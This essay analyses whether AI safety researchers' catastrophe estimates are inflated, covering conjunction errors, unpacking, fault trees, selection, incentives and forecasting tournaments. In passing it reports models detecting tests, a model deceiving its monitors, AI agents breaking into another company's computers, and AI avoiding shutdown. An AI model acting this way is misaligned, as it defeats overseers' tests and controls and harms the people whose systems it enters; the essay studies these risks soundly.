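In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a description of a woman named Linda that made her sound like a political activist. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second was chosen by 85% of the students, although it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each answer matched the description rather than how likely it was.

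The experiment closest to safety work took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

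Adding a plausible cause made the same rupture seem more than three times as likely. Other pairs of questions produced smaller effects. Forecasters gave a 0.22% probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

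Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is himself among the people most worried about AI, applied the Istanbul result to futurists in his essay *Burdensome Details*. He warned that they might produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", and that readers might accept a bundle of unsupported claims because a few strong ones were among them. Readers of a narrative like *AI 2027* may likewise find the whole story more believable than the bare statement that AI takes over, even though the story must be less probable.

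However, the Istanbul experiment doesn't establish that the scenario inflated the forecasters' estimates. It shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which one is wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the forecasters who read only about a diplomatic rupture didn't think of Poland, and would have given a higher figure if they had. In that case 0.14% was too low, and the scenario reminded the other group of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman themselves allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities. They also point out that they built their problems to elicit errors, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often people go wrong in ordinary life.

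Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is at least 26 times the 0.38% by 2100 that one group of superforecasters and other experts gave for extinction by AI. A distortion of the size found in Istanbul would leave most of that gap unexplained. The distortion could be larger in people who return to the same scenarios every week, since later experiments found that repeated imagining can strengthen the effect. But it would have to be several times larger than the one the forecasters showed to explain the whole gap.

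### What a list adds and what it hides

Safety teams also break each risk into a list of ways it could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", though both phrases cover the same deaths. Brenner and Koehler call the longer phrase an explicit disjunction and the shorter one an implicit disjunction. Replacing the shorter phrase with the longer one, which psychologists call unpacking, makes the event seem better supported.

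In the theory, a person weighs the support s(H) for a hypothesis against the support s(A) for its alternative:

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an AI catastrophe" brings to mind 1 unit of support and "no AI catastrophe" brings 19. The judged probability of catastrophe is its share of the total, 1/20, or 5%. If a safety team names three routes to catastrophe and each brings 1 unit, the figure rises to 3/22, or about 14%. If a colleague then unpacks the other side into progress stalling, safeguards working and governments stepping in, and this doubles its support to 38, the figure falls to 3/41, or about 7%. The figure has changed twice without anyone learning new facts. Tversky and Koehler report that, in experiments, unpacking a hypothesis raised its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowered it. Safety teams publish many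 detailed accounts of how things go wrong, but far fewer people write equally detailed accounts of AI causing no catastrophe.

Listing more ways a disaster could happen doesn't always make it seem likelier. Carlson and Yates (1989) found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two on its own. They attribute this to people averaging the two likelihoods instead of combining them. If they are right, a planner who adds a far-fetched route to a list that already has a convincing one may make the disaster seem less likely.

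The strongest evidence about lists comes from a study of why a car might not start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. One group of college students saw the full tree, with six branches such as the battery and the ignition system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. Each student divided 100 starting failures among the branches they could see. If the students who saw the shorter trees noticed what was missing, they should have added to "all other problems" all the failures that the first group assigned to the missing branches.

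They moved only a small part of them. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures, including those for a repeat with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" if they had noticed | "Other" as they judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 47 in 100 | 14 in 100 |
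| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 61 in 100 | 23 in 100 |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 44 in 100 | 22 in 100 |

The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they still left out half of what the diagram had left out. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. A short list of dangers can therefore make the total danger look smaller, and a longer list can correct the mistake. If the same thing happens with AI, someone who reads a risk report organised around three threat models will give too little weight to dangers the company did not list.

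*Fault Trees* also contains evidence for the other side, because presenting one branch as two raised its perceived importance. The column for what people should have said comes from the students or mechanics who saw the full tree, not from garage records. Like the Istanbul forecasts, the study shows an inconsistency between groups but doesn't establish any true rates.

### One risk, two totals

An analyst can make the same risk look large or small by how they divide it up. For example, an analyst estimating the chance that an AI agent causes a major blackout in the next ten years might list ten separate routes and be unwilling to put any of them below 2%. If each gets 2% and the routes are independent, the overall probability is about 18%. The same analyst could instead list five steps that all have to happen: somebody builds a capable enough agent, the agent gets access to a grid, it does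 something harmful there, the safeguards fail, and the operators don't contain the damage. At 50% for each step, the overall probability is about 3%.

Both totals are open to objection. The 2% is the weak point in the list of routes. People rarely write down estimates as small as 0.05%, so rounding alone can make ten negligible routes add up to a serious risk. The routes may also overlap, so that the analyst counts some blackouts twice.

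The analyst has to estimate the probability of each step in the chain assuming that all the earlier steps have already happened. An agent that has got into a grid and begun to do harm there is probably more capable than the average agent, so the safeguards are less likely to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 33%, not 3%. The chain also covers only one route to the blackout, so the analyst has to add separately any route that skips one of the five steps, such as an operator giving the agent control on purpose.

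Slovic and colleagues mention a real case of steps that were not independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the cables controlling the plant's safety systems ran too close together. If each system had a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail together one time in 100,000. Layers of AI safeguards could also fail together, because a model that can deceive the people testing it may also be able to deceive the people monitoring it.

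Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known chain of probabilities on the worried side. It multiplies six conditional probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to get about 5%. The first is the chance that the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. Adding only ten percentage points to each of the first five figures brings the product to 12%.

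Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the same method to argue for a low probability. By transformative AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of human labor. They list ten events that have to occur, including cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip production and no war that derails progress. Their estimates range from 16%, for getting the running cost below $25 an hour, to 95%, for avoiding a severe depression. Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%.

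They admit that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answer two objections. The first is that they overlooked parallel paths, to which they reply that they chose generic steps that don't assume any particular algorithm. The second is that they failed to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps. They reply that several of their figures do change in a world on its way to AGI, where they expect chip factories to be built faster but also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war.

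The second reply correctly shows that conditioning can lower a figure as well as raise it, but the result is still sensitive to errors in the individual steps. The typical step in their chain has a probability of about 58%. If it were 80%, the answer would be about 11%, or 27 times as high. An analyst could easily be wrong by 20 points about events like these, and the errors may not cancel out if the analyst is generally too pessimistic about technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this way of arriving at a small number the multiple-stage fallacy.

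The chance of an AI catastrophe could be higher than the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for transformative AGI. They distinguish disasters that need cheap AI at enormous scale from those that an AI could cause with a single exceptional act, such as designing a lethal virus. They note that cost is irrelevant to the second kind, which their estimate doesn't cover.

To get a sound estimate, the analyst usually has to multiply the probabilities along each route and then add the results across routes. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a sports fan who reasons that the team will reach the playoffs if it beats one rival, or if that rival loses to two others. They think breaking a problem down this way gives some protection against conjunction errors, though people still have to supply the numbers by intuition. Like a conditional forecast, it also lets two people find the step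 on which they disagree.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's observations counts against the inflation claim. Scenarios favour outcomes reached by a single series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. They poorly convey equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If an AI catastrophe would look like Boaz Barak's "hot mess" of many smaller failures, people who think in stories may well underestimate its probability, and may overestimate the probability of a single clever plot.

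### Vivid dangers and ignored probabilities

The claim that imagining a disaster makes it seem likelier is partly about people who hear about these scenarios in the news. Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They estimated that homicide killed nearly four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes killed about twice as many as homicide. They also estimated that tornadoes killed over 560 people a year, when the true figure was about 100. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had the same bias in their coverage. They printed three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, though diseases killed about 16 times as many people. The researchers did not blame the newspapers outright, because readers' interests also influence what editors print.

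Researchers have concluded that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates. Safety teams can't fully avoid this by writing carefully, because a reader may remember a scenario about an engineered virus but forget that it was described as only a possibility.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified a different problem in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong feeling, people tend to focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance of one. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18.

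People can neglect probability without overestimating it. They might accept that a danger has a 0.1% chance and still respond much as they would at 10%, so giving them a more accurate estimate would achieve little. Under the precaution rule, a danger 99 times as likely justifies paying up to 99 times as much, but the people who faced the shock paid less than one and a half times as much. It is fairer to accuse people of neglecting probability when the measure is expensive, because a cheap safeguard can be worth having whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

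### Whether professionals are different

Most of these experiments used students, who spent a few minutes on questions that had no consequences for them. Safety researchers spend years on their scenarios and have colleagues who argue with them, but the evidence doesn't show that expertise removes the effects. The Istanbul forecasters were misled by the invasion of Poland scenario, and the mechanics overlooked half of the missing causes. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 practising physicians to rank symptoms by how likely they were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung or in a similar case. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as likelier than the unusual symptom alone.

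Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes scenario exercises that are closer to what planners do. Experts worked through detailed routes to several possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to so many of the futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100%, although only one future could occur. The effect was stronger in the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, than in hedgehogs, who see events through one big theory. The foxes seem to have made this error because they were willing to take every scenario seriously, which is a virtue in a planner.

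An expert in this position can at least notice the error, because the probabilities don't add up to 100%. A team that writes only disaster scenarios can't notice it this way unless it also estimates the probability that things go well and checks that the total is 100%.

Training and better questions reduce the error. In a version of the Linda problem with rating scales, 82% of undergraduates made it, against 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Wording also made a large difference in a question about heart attacks. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had one, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. With the same wording, the rate fell to 11% among students who first had to estimate how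 many of the men were over 55. A safety team could similarly ask its members to imagine 1,000 companies in the same position and estimate in how many a model would try to escape, and then in how many it would try and succeed.

Years of work on a scenario could raise or lower a researcher's estimate of its likelihood. Repetition makes the disaster easier to picture, but someone who works through the details of an attack may also discover that it needs a rare material or a skill that few people have. An undergraduate who imagines a Ford victory for five minutes has little time to discover obstacles of this kind.

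The classic experiments concerned elections, engines and diplomacy, so using them to judge warnings about AI is an extrapolation. A direct test would randomly assign researchers and forecasters to two groups. One group would spend a week writing a detailed account of an AI takeover, and the other an equally detailed account of a decade without one. Before and afterwards, both would estimate the probability of a takeover and of 50 smaller AI incidents, each with a deadline in the next year. Comparing how the two groups' takeover estimates changed would show how much imagining matters. Checking the forecasts of smaller incidents against what happened would show whether imagining had made people more or less accurate, which the original studies couldn't do. Comparing safety researchers with everyone else is no substitute, because people who were already worried may be the ones who choose safety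 work.

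## How selection, incentives and inside knowledge shape the warnings

Safety staff may give high estimates of catastrophe because worried people choose safety work, because they or their employers gain from alarm, or because they know things that outsiders don't. All three can be true of the same person. Outsiders have more reason to defer to the estimates the more they reflect inside knowledge rather than selection or incentives.

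### Who goes into safety work

If selection explains the high estimates, people should already be worried before they join a safety team, and their estimates shouldn't change much afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 machine learning researchers put the risk of extinction above 10%. One in ten of these 500 takes a job in safety, as does one in 200 of the other 9,500. Safety teams then have 50 worried members and about 48 others. Roughly half the safety staff put the risk above 10%, compared with one in twenty in the whole field, even though nobody has learned anything on the job.

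The 500 may have had good reasons for their worry, so selection doesn't make it mistaken. But an outsider who has already weighed those reasons shouldn't count them again each time another team member repeats them. If fifty people joined because the same book convinced them, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety work, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. If many others joined for the same reason, this selection would make worry common across Anthropic regardless of what its staff saw there. Selection could also explain Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned, if less worried employees tend to leave early. Inside knowledge would explain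 it equally well, since senior employees see more.

The people who warn of extinction are also only one part of the safety field. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes. The review counted topics rather than opinions, and researchers who publish on security flaws may still fear extinction. But a headline about what "AI safety researchers" believe may describe only those whose fears led them to work on extinction.

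### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between what AI experts know about safety research and how worried they are. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship.

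Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew this term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

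The differences were larger on some narrower questions. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, which would mean that sceptics who read more would worry more. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if nobody ever changed their mind, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about alignment than people who think of AI as an ordinary tool. Recruitment may have strengthened the correlation, since the fellowship brought in people who had both read the literature and chosen safety work. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may also have been more likely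 to reply.

The survey included an experiment that could have helped separate learning from selection. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, including a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid near-term scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish that the passages had an effect. This is only weak evidence against learning. Just 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the questions that followed, and the reading took less than five minutes, so years of study might still change people's minds.

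An hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 changed some attendees' estimates of AI risk. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

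The newcomers may have responded to good arguments, or to a confident speaker whose view they could guess. Nobody heard a comparable talk arguing the opposite view, so the results fit either explanation.

Selection seems to have mattered much more than persuasion at Harvard. The audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone spoke, and the event raised it by about six points. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Some of the initial gap may come from the passage of time and from the Harvard question's assumption that companies would go unimpeded, which the earlier survey didn't include. Still, among people who had chosen to attend an event on extinction, those who had read a great deal about the danger arrived no more worried than those who had read little.

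### Whether alarm sells AI

If incentives explain the warnings, they should help the companies, cost the speakers little and sound more alarming in public than in private.

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that AI's boosters and doomers are more alike than they seem, because both "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". If a system is powerful enough that it might end civilisation, it can presumably also write a company's software. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She thinks they believe whatever people in the industry tell them, and ignore outside critics or label them sceptics. Ball accepts that AI is dangerous, listing harms from disinformation to possible help with bioweapons, but worries that talk of extinction distracts from the power AI companies already have.

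Showing that the warnings are sincere answers the cruder charge that staff invent their fears to sell a product, but it doesn't answer Ball, who thinks the industry has told this story so successfully that it now seems to believe it. In his resignation post, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* carries in Croatian, Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in public but express fear in private. If the fear were marketing, they would express it more in public than in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't check it.

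Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is also poor advertising. Anthropic built its business partly on the claim that it puts responsible development first, and Hubinger, its head of alignment science, was telling customers that the hardest part of the job was not on track. Ball would point out that the admission could still have advertised the technology's power.

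The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced that human-level AI was close wanted to slow the technology down, but gave the companies free publicity and convinced governments that they had to have it. He suggests that this hype may partly explain why the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed Anthropic so hard to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Marcus wants society to do much more about AI safety, and fears that people will ignore warnings when they matter.

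Marcus could be right about these effects even if the warnings were accurate, because true reports that a technology is powerful also attract people who want power. To show that the warnings fed the race, he would need evidence that separates their effect from that of the products, which governments and investors might have wanted anyway. His account is plausible, but he offers no such evidence.

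A warning can also protect the company that issues it. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors about "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Companies describe risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for failing to disclose them. The passage is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic fears these dangers, though it hardly proves that the company was using them as a sales pitch.

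### Warnings that cost something

A warning is better evidence of sincere belief if giving it requires a sacrifice that someone who didn't believe it would be unwilling to make. Coxon's resignation meets this test fairly well. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. He is also leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he is giving up the pay he could earn at a competitor.

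Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, and his post had over 115 million views within about a day, so he didn't leave with nothing. But the equity gives him little reason to exaggerate, because he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably reduce the value of his shares. Mills doesn't say what the lost Anthropic equity was worth. She notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares, so leaving cost them less.

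Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong. Resignations also give outsiders a one-sided sample of what staff conclude. Someone who becomes more worried may quit and say so publicly, while a colleague who becomes less worried keeps working and says nothing publicly. Some staff are as worried as Coxon but stay. Stanciuc describes his view that researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

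Hubinger sacrificed less by making his statement, since he was still in his job at the time. But he took some risk, because few employers like a senior member of staff announcing that they have no plan.

Caution can also cost companies money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Shelving a new flagship model is probably much more expensive than a short pause in training, because the company loses sales and competitors get time to catch up. A company can recover some of that cost if the public concludes that the model was too powerful to sell.

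OpenAI's pause and shelved release are good evidence that it was worried about what its current models might do, but they don't show much about what it expects over the next decade. Its agents had broken into another company's computers that summer, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and tighter regulation. That gave OpenAI reason enough to take either step, whether or not it believed AI could cause human extinction.

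### What insiders can see

If inside knowledge explains the estimates, outsiders who get the same access should move towards the insiders' view. METR's reviewers did so on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Staff also know how unreleased models behave, which incidents the company hasn't yet disclosed and how well the safeguards work in practice. Coxon told Mills that models detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Insiders are well placed to notice this behavior, which matters to everyone who relies on the test results. They can also notice when a fear is overdone. Coxon thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead.

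Access should help most with predictions about the next year or so, because staff can already see the models that outsiders will get later. According to Reporter.gr, Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. That prediction is too vague to score, but his job did give him some information about the period it covers.

The risk of extinction within a decade also depends on questions that people learn much less about by working at an AI company. Staff can see how fast models are improving and, to some extent, what goals current models pursue. They have no special knowledge of whether killing every human would still be difficult for a very capable AI, or of how governments would respond to the danger.

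Inside information might do little to settle disagreements about the risk. Suppose news from inside a company leads two people to double their estimates of the chance of superintelligence within ten years, from 30% to 60%. One thinks superintelligence would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, so their estimate of the risk rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. The other thinks the chance is 30%, so theirs rises from 9% to 18%. Both were right to take the news seriously, but the second person's estimate is still 30 times the first's.

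A 2022 forecasting tournament provides some evidence that private knowledge of what was coming didn't drive the highest estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. If they had known something important about the next few years, their short-range forecasts should have stood out too. The worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, an easy mistake to make when most of one's colleagues agree. Karger and colleagues think that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. A worried forecaster could reply that both sides expect the same capabilities and disagree only about where those will lead.

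### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 informed people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI and had them work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists in AI or related fields. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, referred by the effective altruism community, a movement that has long worried about AI, and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

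The participants read background material, debated online and by video, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
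|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small fall in the concerned participants' forecasts had little to do with the debate. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts cited, as a reason, growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The two sides also understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

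The participants then looked for near-term questions whose answers might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

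A particular answer could change a disagreement much more than the average suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful question with two hypothetical people, each of whom names an event with a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person who starts at 25% would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% would rise to 3.37% or fall to 0.41%. If both had named the same event, the gap between them would shrink from 24 points to less than 3 if it happened and grow to about 29 if it didn't. Weighting these results by 20% and 80% gives an average gap of 24 points, the same as at the start. The average gap never changes when two people agree on an event's probability and the same person's estimate would stay higher either way, though one of the possible answers might nearly end their disagreement.

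Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population. The sceptics also took the risk this century seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

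The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Safety teams are likely to see such a demonstration first, so their unpublished incidents could matter a lot to sceptics. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, so forecasts within a group may not be independent.

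The two medians don't represent AI experts in general, because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly. The study also didn't test what happens when a sceptic gains access to unreleased models.

### Following people into the job

Researchers could learn more by following the same people into and out of safety teams. They would ask applicants for their risk estimates before hiring, after a year and after they leave. They would also need to question applicants who weren't hired, to separate the effect of the job from the effect of AI news, which changes everyone's views. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one.

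| What researchers would compare | Selection | Incentives | Inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff and rejected applicants, before hiring and a year later | Both start high and change alike | Staff become more alarmed in public | Staff change more, even in private |
| Anonymous and public estimates | Much the same | Anonymous ones are lower | Much the same |
| Estimates before and after leaving and selling shares | Little change | Public estimates fall | Little change at first |
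| Independent reviewers before and after gaining access | Little change | Little change | They move towards the staff's view |

If colleagues pick up extreme views from one another, as Nathan Lambert suggests, the first comparison is harder to interpret, because new staff could become more worried through conversation alone. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare new members of the same team who get access to restricted test results at different times. The results are probably responsible if estimates rise only when people see them, while conversation is probably responsible if estimates rise in the first few months whether or not people have seen any results.

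Forecasts of smaller events with deadlines would again show whether people had become more accurate as well as more worried. But in a team as small as ten, colleagues can easily guess who gave which answer, so several companies would have to pool their results before anyone could safely contradict their employer.

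## What AI forecasting records show about the worried and the sceptical

People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who doubt it have both made forecasts that others can now check. Most of these forecasts are about what AI systems can do, a few are about the risk ratings companies give their own models, and hardly any are about harm. A good record on capabilities or ratings therefore supports someone's view of catastrophe only if the same skill carries over to predicting harm.

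### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians.

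| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The 0.38% that Carissa Véliz cites comes only from the superforecasters, and the AI experts' figure was about eight times as high. Evan Hubinger's 10% within a decade is far above both groups' forecasts, since even the experts gave extinction only a 1.1% chance by 2050. Both groups made their forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT, so some of the forecasters may give higher figures now.

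The superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still took it seriously. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one. Their answers fit the precaution rule, and Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI risk as underfunded.

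The organisers couldn't reward participants for being right about 2100, so they rewarded those who best predicted other participants' answers. The five AI experts who did this best, a fifth of the AI expert group, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole. This is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less, because five people is a small sample and guessing a group's opinion is a different skill from predicting events. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at guessing one another's answers, which may only mean that they had spent more time talking to each other.

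### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The experts had predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities the two groups gave to the results AI systems went on to achieve on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

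The four outcomes are evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes had been independent, all four together would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they weren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1. The experts were also surprised, since on average they had put the odds at about three to one against what happened.

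Another possible explanation for the AI experts' lead is that specialists tend to expect a lot from their own subject. Climate experts, like AI experts, expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but in their case the optimism made the forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

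Across all resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Superforecasters' reputation is therefore weaker support for their 0.38% estimate than it may seem, and the experts' lead on AI benchmarks is weak support for their 3%. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they could miss a link between worry and skill at forecasting AI in particular. There were too few AI questions to test for one properly.

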